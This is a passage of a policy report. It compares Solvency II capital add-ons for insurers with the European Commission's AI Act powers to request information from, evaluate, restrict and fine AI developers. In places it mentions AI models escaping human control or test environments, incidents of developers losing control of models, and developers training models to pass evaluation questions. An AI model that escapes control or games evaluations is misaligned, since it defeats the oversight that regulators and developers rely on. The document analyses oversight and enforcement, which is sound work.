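A supervisor can raise the capital requirement only if the insurer's system of governance deviates significantly from the directive's standards. The supervisor considers whether the insurer has implemented a requirement badly or not at all, how the deviation affects the management of the business, how long it will last, and what loss the insurer and its policyholders could suffer. It must also allow for different ways of organizing a company, so an insurer with 30 employees does not need the risk department of a multinational.

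Next, the deviation must prevent the insurer from properly identifying, measuring, monitoring, managing and reporting its risks. A missing chapter on IT risks does not prove this, because the insurer may understand those risks well and have failed to write them down. Insurers often argue this when they receive an order about documentation. The supervisor can make the finding more easily if the board could not answer questions about the missing risk, or if the insurer has no one who can calculate it.

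Finally, other measures must be unlikely to improve the situation sufficiently within an appropriate time, which the European Commission limits to six months. This condition is probably the main obstacle to imposing an add-on for a weak ORSA, because an insurer can usually rewrite its ORSA in less than six months, and a remediation order is usually enough to make it do so. DSV Insurance said it had complied with its orders before the inspection report arrived, which would make this finding hard to justify. Replacing old computer systems, rebuilding a risk department or changing the habits of a board that has ignored earlier orders takes more than six months.

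The amount of the add-on is harder to set than for the other grounds. Article 37 requires it to be proportionate to the material risks that arise from the deficiencies, but the standard formula doesn't measure deficiencies such as a board's failure to read its ORSA. The supervisor weighs the same factors as before and, where appropriate, looks at earlier add-ons for comparable defects at similar insurers, though there are so few add-ons that it may not find any. Two competent supervisors could therefore set quite different amounts for the same weakness, and an insurer facing the higher one would have some reason to complain.

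Supervisors can combine the grounds. According to a note on EIOPA's dashboard of add-ons, one non-life insurer had an add-on in 2021 under both (a) and (c). The river-valley insurer could also face an add-on under both if the formula understated its flood risk and its risk function could not detect the error.

Governance add-ons burden an insurer slightly less than other add-ons because they don't increase its risk margin. This margin is the part of technical provisions that covers the cost of holding capital until the insurer has paid all its claims. A higher SCR normally increases the margin, which reduces own funds. An insurer with an add-on under ground (a) therefore has a higher requirement and lower own funds to meet it. Article 37(5) excludes governance add-ons from the risk margin calculation, probably because the margin reflects what another insurer would need in order to take over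 the policies, and that insurer would not take over the bad management.

### From first notice to removal

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2012* (2015) sets out the procedure for imposing a capital add-on. The supervisor notifies the insurer that it intends to set an add-on, explains why and gives the insurer a deadline to respond. The supervisor must consider the response before deciding. In its response, the insurer can produce evidence that its risks are smaller than the supervisor thinks, or show that it has already corrected the fault.

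The supervisor can demand further information and require the insurer to calculate the add-on to the supervisor's specifications. The Commission's reason is that the insurer has the most accurate and recent data. This may be awkward when the add-on is for governance failings, since the risk function whose work the supervisor distrusts could be doing the calculation.

The decision must be in writing. It states the reasons for the add-on, its amount, how it was calculated and the date from which it applies. Where relevant, it also sets a deadline for remedying the deficiencies and the frequency of progress reports. It must be detailed enough for the insurer to understand what it has to do to have the add-on removed. For the river-valley insurer, "appoint a qualified head of risk management and calculate the combined loss from a severe flood" would meet this standard, but "improve your ORSA"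 hardly would.

Under grounds (b) and (c), the supervisor must also ensure that the insurer makes every effort to remedy the deficiencies. The supervisor reviews every add-on at least once a year, and sooner if circumstances change materially. It can then maintain, change or remove the add-on, and must remove it once the insurer has remedied the deficiencies that led to it.

Add-ons are more visible than most orders because an insurer's annual solvency report must show them separately from the rest of the SCR and briefly explain the supervisor's justification. Policyholders, investors and journalists can therefore learn about an add-on even in a country where a remediation order would remain confidential.

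*Directive (EU) 2025/2* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) keeps this disclosure rule but splits the solvency report into one part for policyholders and one for market professionals. The separate figure for the add-on goes in the professionals' part. Policyholders get a brief description of the insurer's capital management and risk profile, so they may have to read the other part to find the add-on.

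The amending directive entered into force on January 28, 2025, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2025/2* gives January 29, 2027 as the deadline for national laws. Insurers and supervisors will apply most of the new rules from the following day. Ground (c) is unchanged. The main change to Article 37 is a fifth ground, (e), which covers an insurer that meets its SCR only because of a transitional measure and has failed to submit either the required plan for phasing the measure out or the annual progress report. A missing document other than the ORSA can thus contribute directly to an add-on.

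Other changes will give supervisors more options to try before they consider an add-on, which could make governance add-ons even rarer. Their review of an insurer's governance will expressly cover whether its directors and heads of key functions are fit and proper, and they will have an explicit power to require the insurer to remove anyone who is not. Small and non-complex insurers may carry out the ORSA every two years and use other simplifications, but the supervisor can ask an insurer to give these up if its governance is ineffective.

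In October 2025, the European Commission also adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 29.10.2025 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) to bring its detailed rules into line with the directive. The regulation's full title lists own funds, disclosure and several other subjects, but not capital add-ons.

### What does an add-on cost?

A hypothetical insurer has an SCR of €200 million and own funds of €320 million, so its solvency ratio is 160%. Its supervisor imposes a governance add-on of 10%.

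1. The SCR rises by €20 million to €220 million.
2. The solvency ratio falls to 320 / 220, or about 145%.
3. To restore a ratio of 160%, the insurer needs own funds of 1.6 × 220 = €352 million, which is €32 million more than it has.
4. If capital costs 6% a year, the extra €32 million costs €1.92 million a year.

The cost of capital here is the return investors demand beyond what the insurer can earn by investing their money safely. The 6% rate is an assumption. From January 30, 2027, the amended directive sets a 4.75% rate for calculating the risk margin, and at that rate the annual cost would be €1.52 million.

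Over two years, the add-on would cost €3.84 million at the 6% rate, slightly more than the Central Bank of Ireland's fine on AXA Life Europe. But this comparison overstates the add-on's deterrent effect, because an insurer never recovers a fine, while it still owns the €32 million and can return it to shareholders once the supervisor removes the add-on.

Instead of raising capital, the insurer could buy reinsurance or sell risky investments until its SCR before the add-on fell from €200 million to €180 million. This would bring the total back to €200 million and the ratio back to 160%, but the insurer would lose some profit. It could also do nothing, because a ratio of 145% is legal. The add-on would then cost it little unless customers, investors or rating agencies expected a higher ratio.

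Real add-ons have often been larger. At the end of 2020, they made up 25% of the total SCR of the insurers concerned. If that total includes the add-on, as the wording suggests, an add-on of that size raises the original requirement by a third. For the insurer in the example, it would be about €67 million and would lower the ratio to 120%. Restoring the ratio to 160% would take about €107 million, which would cost €6.4 million a year.

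### What if the insurer falls below its SCR?

Once a supervisor imposes an add-on, the higher figure replaces the old SCR for legal purposes. An insurer can therefore breach its capital requirement without losing any money. A second invented insurer has the same SCR of €200 million but own funds of only €210 million. The add-on lowers its ratio from 105% to about 95%, leaving it €10 million short.

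Article 138, set out in EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement*, then applies. The insurer must inform its supervisor immediately if it no longer meets the SCR or is at risk of missing it in the next three months. It has two months to submit a realistic recovery plan for approval and six months to meet the SCR again, by finding more capital or taking less risk. The supervisor can extend the six months by another three. If the add-on applies from March 1 and the insurer notices the breach that day, its plan is due by May 1 and it must meet the SCR by September 1, or by December 1 if the supervisor grants the full extension.

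Correcting the governance fault would also solve the problem, since the supervisor would then have to remove the add-on. But the insurer can hardly count on correcting it in time. The supervisor imposed the add-on because it thought other measures were unlikely to correct the fault within at most six months, and the insurer has about the same time to restore its capital. The insurer would be wise to seek the €10 million while it corrects its governance.

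An insurer with a poor ORSA may also fail to notice that it has breached its SCR, because it uses the ORSA to check that it complies continuously. Under EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on supervisory practices and expectations*, if a supervisor discovers the breach first, for instance during an inspection, the two months for the recovery plan run from the date that the supervisor gives in its notification.

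Article 138 allows much longer extensions, of up to seven years, but only if EIOPA declares an exceptional adverse situation such as a sudden market crash or a catastrophe. The situation must affect insurers with a significant share of the market, so one insurer's bad governance would not qualify. In exceptional circumstances, a supervisor that expects an insurer's finances to deteriorate further can stop the insurer from freely disposing of its assets.

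The same €20 million add-on is therefore a modest annual expense for an insurer with plenty of spare capital and an emergency for one with little. The difference may have little to do with whose governance was worse.

### How often do supervisors impose add-ons?

EIOPA (2021) reported that seven national supervisors had capital add-ons in place at the end of 2020. The add-ons applied to six non-life insurers and three life insurers, and none was set at group level. They totalled less than 0.1% of all insurers' SCRs, but they were large for most of the nine insurers. They ranged from 1% to 86% of the insurer's SCR, and all but one increased it by at least 10%.

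The number of insurers with add-ons had been higher before. According to EIOPA, it was 23 at the end of 2017 and 21 at the end of 2018, while the number of supervisors using add-ons rose from six to eight. EIOPA (2021) listed 19 insurers for the end of 2019. The total fell to nine the following year, mostly because the figures after Brexit leave out the United Kingdom, whose supervisors had set add-ons for nine of the 19 insurers. In the remaining countries, the number fell from ten to nine.

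EIOPA's *Insurance statistics* now provides figures to the end of 2024 in a dashboard and a spreadsheet, so the current number of add-ons may differ from nine. The written summary for 2020 does not show how many of the nine concerned governance because, unlike the dashboard, it does not sort add-ons by legal ground. The dashboard's categories do not separate a weak ORSA from other governance failures, so the number of add-ons imposed because of a weak ORSA could be zero.

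With so few cases, a single insurer can also distort the averages. One Irish insurer in the data was in liquidation from 2020 to 2022, and an add-on can do little to improve the conduct of a company that is closing down.

Add-ons are rare partly because the law makes supervisors try other measures first. EIOPA (2018) considered the add-on a good measure where alternatives such as an internal model were not adequate, but thought various difficulties had hampered its use. Three years later, it said it would pay particular attention to national supervisors' proposals for using the tool more efficiently. The amended directive requires EIOPA to report on how consistently supervisors use add-ons, which suggests that lawmakers still see a problem. The totals don't show whether add-ons are rare because insurers correct their faults when asked or because supervisors find add-ons too laborious or too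 easy to challenge.

### Published cases

The clearest recent example is the add-on that BaFin imposed on SIGNAL IDUNA along with its order about IT infrastructure. Faulty computer systems are a governance problem under Solvency II, and they fit the conditions of ground (c) well because they can prevent an insurer from measuring its risks correctly and can easily take more than six months to replace.

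The Danish governance orders of July 2019, which Finanstilsynet backed with an add-on, follow the same pattern. The dispute was still before an appeal board in 2022. A supervisor considering a governance add-on has to expect a similar dispute, and it has no formula to justify the amount, whereas it would have one for an add-on under ground (a).

In both cases, the order specified what the insurer had to repair, and the add-on made delay expensive. A weak ORSA was not the sole basis for either case.

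Supervisors can also obtain more capital without an add-on. FIRSTonline (2021) reported in January that the Italian supervisor, IVASS, had inspected the insurer Cattolica's governance and real estate risks, with unfavorable results. IVASS began sanction proceedings and asked for a thorough renewal of the board. It also wanted a remedy plan under the chief executive's responsibility and the rapid completion of a capital increase. Cattolica had raised the first €300 million in October 2020 and still had to raise €200 million. The reported demands did not include an Article 37 add-on.

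The approach to Cattolica addressed both its leadership and its capital, and the sum was large. But it was a request tied to a particular capital increase, whereas an add-on raises the capital requirement itself and stays in force until the supervisor removes it. Six months later, IVASS (2021) issued its own regulation on capital add-ons.

### Can capital make up for bad governance?

Extra capital does not make up for a missing risk manager or a board that does not discuss its ORSA. It may make reform harder, because directors raising €32 million have less time to work on it, and the €1.92 million a year that the capital costs could have paid for more staff in the risk function. If an insurer cannot identify its risks, neither it nor its supervisor knows how much capital would cover them. An add-on of €20 million, for example, would cover little of an unnoticed €200 million risk.

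The argument for add-ons is that policyholders need protection while the insurer makes repairs. A buffer can help without covering every possible loss. If the insurer's unnoticed risk leads to a €15 million loss, an extra €20 million of capital absorbs it, and shareholders bear it.

However, how much protection policyholders gain depends on the insurer's initial solvency ratio. The insurer with a ratio of 105% has to find new capital or reduce its risk, so its policyholders are safer. The insurer with 160% may accept a lower ratio. In that case its own funds stay at €320 million and the add-on provides no additional protection. It only reduces the amount the insurer could lose or pay out in dividends before breaching its SCR, from €120 million to €100 million.

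Add-ons are also meant to push the insurer to correct the fault. Suppose the insurer in the main example could fix its governance with a one-time €3 million project. Removing the add-on would save it €1.92 million a year, so the project would pay for itself in under 19 months. The pressure is weaker if good governance requires permanent spending. A risk department that needed an extra €2.5 million a year would cost more than the add-on, and a board that looked only at these costs would prefer to keep the add-on.

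The supervisor has to ensure that the insurer makes every effort to remedy the deficiencies, so the board cannot choose whether to do so. The supervisor also cannot raise the add-on just to put more pressure on the insurer, because the amount has to stay proportionate to the risks that the deficiencies create. That amount may be lower than the cost of correcting them.

The available data do not show whether the pressure works. According to EIOPA, 18 of the 23 add-ons in place at the end of 2017 had already existed in 2016, so most were not resolved quickly. That is weak evidence against add-ons, because under ground (a) the insurer may have no fault to correct. An insurer with an unusual but well-managed business can keep its add-on for as long as the formula does not suit it. A better test would look only at governance add-ons and compare how long those insurers took to correct their faults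 with how long similar insurers took under an order without an add-on, though this would be difficult with so few cases.

On balance, a governance add-on makes sense alongside a precise remediation order but is a poor substitute for one. It is most useful when the insurer has little spare capital and will need a long time to fix its ORSA. If a well-capitalized insurer has a badly written ORSA, most of the improvement is likely to come from the order. Whether the prospect of an add-on makes insurers less honest in the ORSA depends on how they expect supervisors to respond to bad news.

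## What can the Commission demand of an AI developer whose risk assessment looks deficient?

Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, request safeguards or the model's withdrawal from the EU market, and fine developers that refuse. The Act has no counterpart to Solvency II's capital add-on, because an AI developer has no SCR for a supervisor to raise.

The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, and exercises them through the AI Office. As the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes, the AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, whereas each EU country has its own insurance supervisor. Models released before August 2025 don't have to comply with the Act until August 2027. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to document which of their models the rules already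 cover.

### How does the AI Office find out about a defect?

The most obvious source of evidence of deficiencies is the developer's Model Report, which the AI Office can compare with the Code of Practice and with other developers' reports. If four developers tested whether their models can help with cyberattacks and a fifth did not, the omission is easy to spot. A failed test that the developer left out of the report is much harder to spot, because the report looks complete without it.

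Incident reports can show that an earlier assessment was wrong. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires these reports, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for them. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must report once they reasonably suspect the model was responsible, without waiting for proof.

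However, the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property, and many defects cause no harm for a long time. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, would count as a serious incident only if it led to such harm. Otherwise, a developer only has to decide whether such a gap undermines the justification in its Model Report and requires updating the report.

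The AI Office also gets advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert" that names the provider and describes the facts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, explains in its overview of the enforcement rules that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. On October 9, 2026, the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

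Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaint can concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including the assessment of systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute thinks these companies are well placed to help because they receive technical documentation and know the model better than most people. They might notice, for instance, that a safeguard often fails. But they see at most a summary of the Model Report, and they cannot complain anonymously, so a small company that depends on a model may not want to accuse its supplier.

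People inside a company are more likely than outsiders to know that it has hidden a failed test. In November 2025, the Commission launched a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous, and the AI Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Article 87 of the AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection may not help an employee in California very much, so anonymity is probably more valuable there.

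### Requests for information

The AI Office usually starts with an informal discussion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is quick, and a developer may speak more freely outside a formal investigation. But outsiders cannot tell what the AI Office asked for or whether the developer did it, which is also true of an insurance supervisor's private letters.

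Until August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on developers' goodwill. According to an AI Office official cited in a March report, some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Under Article 91, the Commission can now formally request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for the answer. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*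 that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

Suppose a Model Report concludes that a new model gives attackers little help, but describes only two short tests. The Commission could ask for the results of every cyberattack test the developer ran, with dates and model versions, and for earlier drafts of the report. If the records show that the developer ran no other tests, it was probably careless. If they show a third test that the model failed, and an instruction to delete it from the draft, the developer concealed the risk. If the developer made an honest mistake, the records would show thorough tests that did not reveal what users later found.

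The developer selects the documents it hands over, which weakens this power. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's section on supervising these providers with the latest amendments. That section gives the Commission no power to search a developer's offices or interview its staff, whereas insurance supervisors can carry out inspections. A developer that removed a failed test from its Model Report might also leave it out of its answer to the Commission. It could then be fined for the misleading answer, but only if the Commission found out, perhaps from a whistleblower.

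### What can the Commission's evaluators see?

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risks without first requesting information from the developer, for example if the panel warns of an urgent risk.

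The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to communicate with a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds several forms of access that are more intrusive. The table lists the main ones, with examples of how an evaluator might use them.

| Form of access | Possible use in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| API | Test how the model and its safeguards respond to ordinary customers |
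| Source code | Check whether the developer's software does what the Model Report describes |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and measure how much it could help someone who stole it |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check whether the filters described in the Model Report are switched on |
| The model's state during an interaction | Inspect or change its internal calculations while it answers |
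| Any access the developer's employees have | Test internal versions that lack the safeguards for customers |

The Commission can request only access that is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It would probably not need a model's weights to check whether a public chatbot answers questions about explosives. In its decision, the Commission must specify the form of access and set a deadline, and it may set technical requirements such as a minimum speed. Speed matters because an evaluator may have to run thousands of conversations, which a slow connection could make impossible. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

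Under Article 92, the Commission decides what access it needs and can fine a developer that refuses. This puts it in a much stronger position than METR, which depended on what Anthropic agreed to supply.

The Commission can also require a developer to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could learn what the Commission suspects, or train the model to do well on the test questions. But developers also use logs to detect theft and misuse, so if evaluators had access to the weights while logging was off, an intruder who broke in through their computers might go unnoticed. The regulation addresses this risk mainly by requiring outside experts to maintain appropriate security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them.

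The Commission can appoint these experts from the Scientific Panel, from a standing list or through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would exclude many of the most experienced testers of advanced models, since developers often hire them for this work. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

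The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high threshold makes it hard to delay an evaluation with weak objections.

Even with full access, an evaluation may be inconclusive. It can show that a filter is off or that a model can write working attack software. It is less likely to show whether the model would try to escape human control, because there are no accepted methods for testing this.

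### Measures and commitments

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three types of measures from a provider:

- (a) measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- (b) measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
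- (c) a market restriction, meaning that the provider limits the model's availability in the EU, withdraws it or recalls it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with these requests. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides on a measure, but the Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent.

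The Commission might ask for a mild market restriction, such as offering a model only to vetted customers until the developer has repaired a filter, or a severe one, such as taking the model off the EU market. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

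A recall is practical when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off access. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot retrieve downloaded copies. A restriction on the EU market also does not prevent the developer from selling the model elsewhere or using it internally. In both cases, a model that might escape human control could remain dangerous.

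The Act also contains few rules on how a restriction ends. Perez compared forty AI governance instruments from several parts of the world and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Article 93 likewise sets no test that a developer must pass before returning a withdrawn model to the market. By contrast, a supervisor must tell an insurer how to have a capital add-on removed.

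The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before requesting a measure. During the dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behavior, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

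For example, a developer whose cyberattack tests looked inadequate might commit to stronger filters and regular outside testing. This could reduce the danger within weeks, and the Commission would not have to complete an evaluation first. But nobody would establish why the tests were inadequate, so the developer might keep the same poor method for its next model, and other developers would learn little from the case. Christoph also warns that vague, unenforceable assurances would lead developers to think the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

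Under its own regulation, the European Commission can also reopen proceedings that it opened with a view to a fine and then closed. Possible reasons include ineffective measures, broken commitments, a significant change in the model's systemic risks, and a decision to close the case that was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

Suppose a developer persuades the Commission to close a case by submitting three successful tests of a new filter, and a former employee later reveals a fourth test that the filter failed. The Commission can reopen the case. This discourages concealment, because a developer that hides a bad result can never be sure that the case will stay closed. But the rule does not require intent to mislead, so a developer that submitted a wrong figure by mistake could also have its case reopened.

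### Can the Commission order a better assessment?

The AI Act does not clearly give the Commission the power to make a developer redo a poor assessment of systemic risk. Article 93(1)(a) concerns compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but the duty to assess systemic risk is in Article 55. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the consolidated text as of July 27, shows that they did not change this wording.

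The omission matters because the duties in Article 55 apply "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54, so those two articles do not include them. The drafters did name Article 55 in Article 91, which lists the documents that the Commission can request.

Read literally, the text would force the Commission to rely on Article 93(1)(b), which requires it to evaluate the model under Article 92 and find a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. That makes sense for a dangerous model, but not for every deficient assessment. If the Commission judged a Model Report as METR judged Anthropic's Risk Report, accepting the low risk rating but not the evidence for it, it would have no serious concern about the model and so could not use (b) to obtain better evidence. Even for a dangerous model, (b) covers only "mitigation measures", and a developer could argue that rewriting an assessment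 is not one.

Unlike the Commission, an insurance supervisor can order a company to correct its risk assessment without showing that the omitted risks threaten the company. Finanstilsynet used this power when it ordered DSV Insurance to include all material risks in its ORSA.

The Commission's power can arguably be read more broadly. Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* prints with the article, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce the obligations of general-purpose AI providers, and it does not exclude those in Article 55. EU courts consider both a law's recitals and its purpose when interpreting it. It would be strange for lawmakers to impose their most important safety duties on these developers and then let the Commission request compliance only with the lesser ones. However, a recital cannot override the clear wording of an article.

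The Commission could also address part of the problem through Article 53, which requires technical documentation. For a model with systemic risk, this documentation must describe how the developer evaluated the model and the results. If a developer documented its tests badly, the Commission could request a correction under (a). This would not help much if the developer accurately documented tests that were too weak.

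Article 53 also obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this duty could include complying with a measure requested under Article 93. But the duty applies only to powers the Commission has, so the argument does not settle whether the Commission can request a better assessment.

Commentators tend to describe this power without mentioning the missing reference to Article 55. The Future of Life Institute, for example, writes that the Commission may request measures to comply with providers' "obligations", and Christoph also refers to obligations in general. Most readers would expect the law to say this, but a developer's lawyers would start from the actual wording.

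The omission may be a drafting error, or lawmakers may have wanted stronger evidence before the Commission interfered with a developer's judgment about systemic risk. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Article 93(1)(c), which allows the Commission to request a recall when "necessary and appropriate" and does not expressly require an evaluation first. The Commission would then need more evidence to request a better filter than to request a recall.

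The omission of Article 55 from Article 93(1)(a) probably protects developers less than it seems to. Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers for infringing the Act's "relevant provisions", which are not limited to Articles 53 and 54. A developer that learns in a dialogue with the Commission that its assessment appears to breach Article 55 therefore has good reason to correct it, even if the Commission could not formally request this under Article 93(1)(a). But proceedings for a fine are slower than an instruction, and better suited to punishing a breach than to specifying what a good assessment would contain. Adding Article 55 to Article 93(1)(a) would give the Commission a clear equivalent of the remediation order that insurance supervisors use.

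### Urgent cases

Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

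The Commission could block a model's release while it investigates, and a prima facie breach of Article 55 would be enough to justify this. For example, two days before a planned release, a whistleblower might send the AI Office a test in which the model gave detailed help with a biological weapon. If the test was missing from the Model Report, the Commission could block the release without first completing an evaluation, and the gap in Article 93(1)(a) would not prevent it from doing so.

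Interim measures may be mistaken because the Commission imposes them before it has heard all the evidence. For example, a whistleblower might not know that the developer has since fixed the fault and repeated the test. A few weeks' delay could cost a leading developer a lot of revenue, and the regulation does not set a maximum duration for the measures.

The legal basis for interim measures is also open to question. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which authorize it to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. Neither paragraph mentions interim measures. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lawmakers themselves gave the Commission the power to order them. A developer might argue that the Commission cannot give itself such a power through an implementing regulation. The Commission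 could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request market restrictions and that the regulation only governs how it acts in urgent cases.

It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies to models not yet on the market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test environment. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

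### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The AI Office needs skilled people to read Model Reports, ask the right questions and run evaluations. In July, a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) said the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its new powers, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

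Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced. He writes that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk is small, and that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. He cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

A member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission's work.

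The Commission has also proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would grow from 72 to 110 people, well short of Pour Demain's figure. The AI Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel and on its new Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. Its workload is growing too. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models and AI systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines.

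METR needed three reviewers for even a relatively lightweight review of one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. The AI Office receives Model Reports and regular updates from many developers. It can probably read them all and ask sensible questions, but it is unlikely to have enough experts to examine more than a few models in depth at once. For the rest, it will have to rely largely on the developers' own tests.

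## What conduct can the Commission fine, and how large can the fine be?

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for false answers and withheld documents as well as poor risk assessments, which matters because the AI Office has to rely largely on developers' own tests. These fines differ from the daily penalties that lawmakers introduced in July 2026 for some AI products.

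### The four grounds

Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- (a) infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- (b) failed to comply with an information request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- (c) failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, such as a market restriction;
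- (d) failed to give the Commission access to a model for a model evaluation.

Ground (a) is the broadest. It covers the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can fine a developer for a poor assessment even though its power to order a better one is doubtful. The Future of Life Institute thinks (a) probably also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission within two weeks that a model has reached the computing threshold for systemic risk.

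Ground (b) may not cover Model Reports, which developers normally submit without a formal request. If a report omits a failed test, the Commission could call it misleading information, since (b) does not expressly limit that term to answers to a request. But the Future of Life Institute summarizes the ground as supplying deficient information under Article 91. On that reading, the Commission would have to use (a), or first formally ask the developer whether the report lists every relevant test. If the developer falsely says yes, (b) applies on either reading.

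Article 101 also does not list breaking a binding commitment as grounds for a fine. If a developer promises stronger filters to end an investigation and never installs them, the Commission can reopen the case, but it would probably have to base any fine on the original breach.

### When is a developer at fault?

The AI Act does not define "intentionally or negligently", but the EU courts have interpreted the same words in other laws. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the rules. Management does not need to have known about the conduct. If the courts apply this test to AI developers, a company could be liable when an engineer deletes a failed test, even if the board did not know about it.

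A developer that never tested whether its model can help with cyberattacks would find it hard to deny negligence, because the Code of Practice requires providers to always consider that risk. A developer that used the best known tests and got a wrong answer was not at fault, and the Commission should not fine it. Removing a failed test from a Model Report would normally be intentional. A developer that honestly reports that its safeguards often fail has not breached its duty to assess the risk, though the Commission could still fine it for releasing the model without adequate safeguards.

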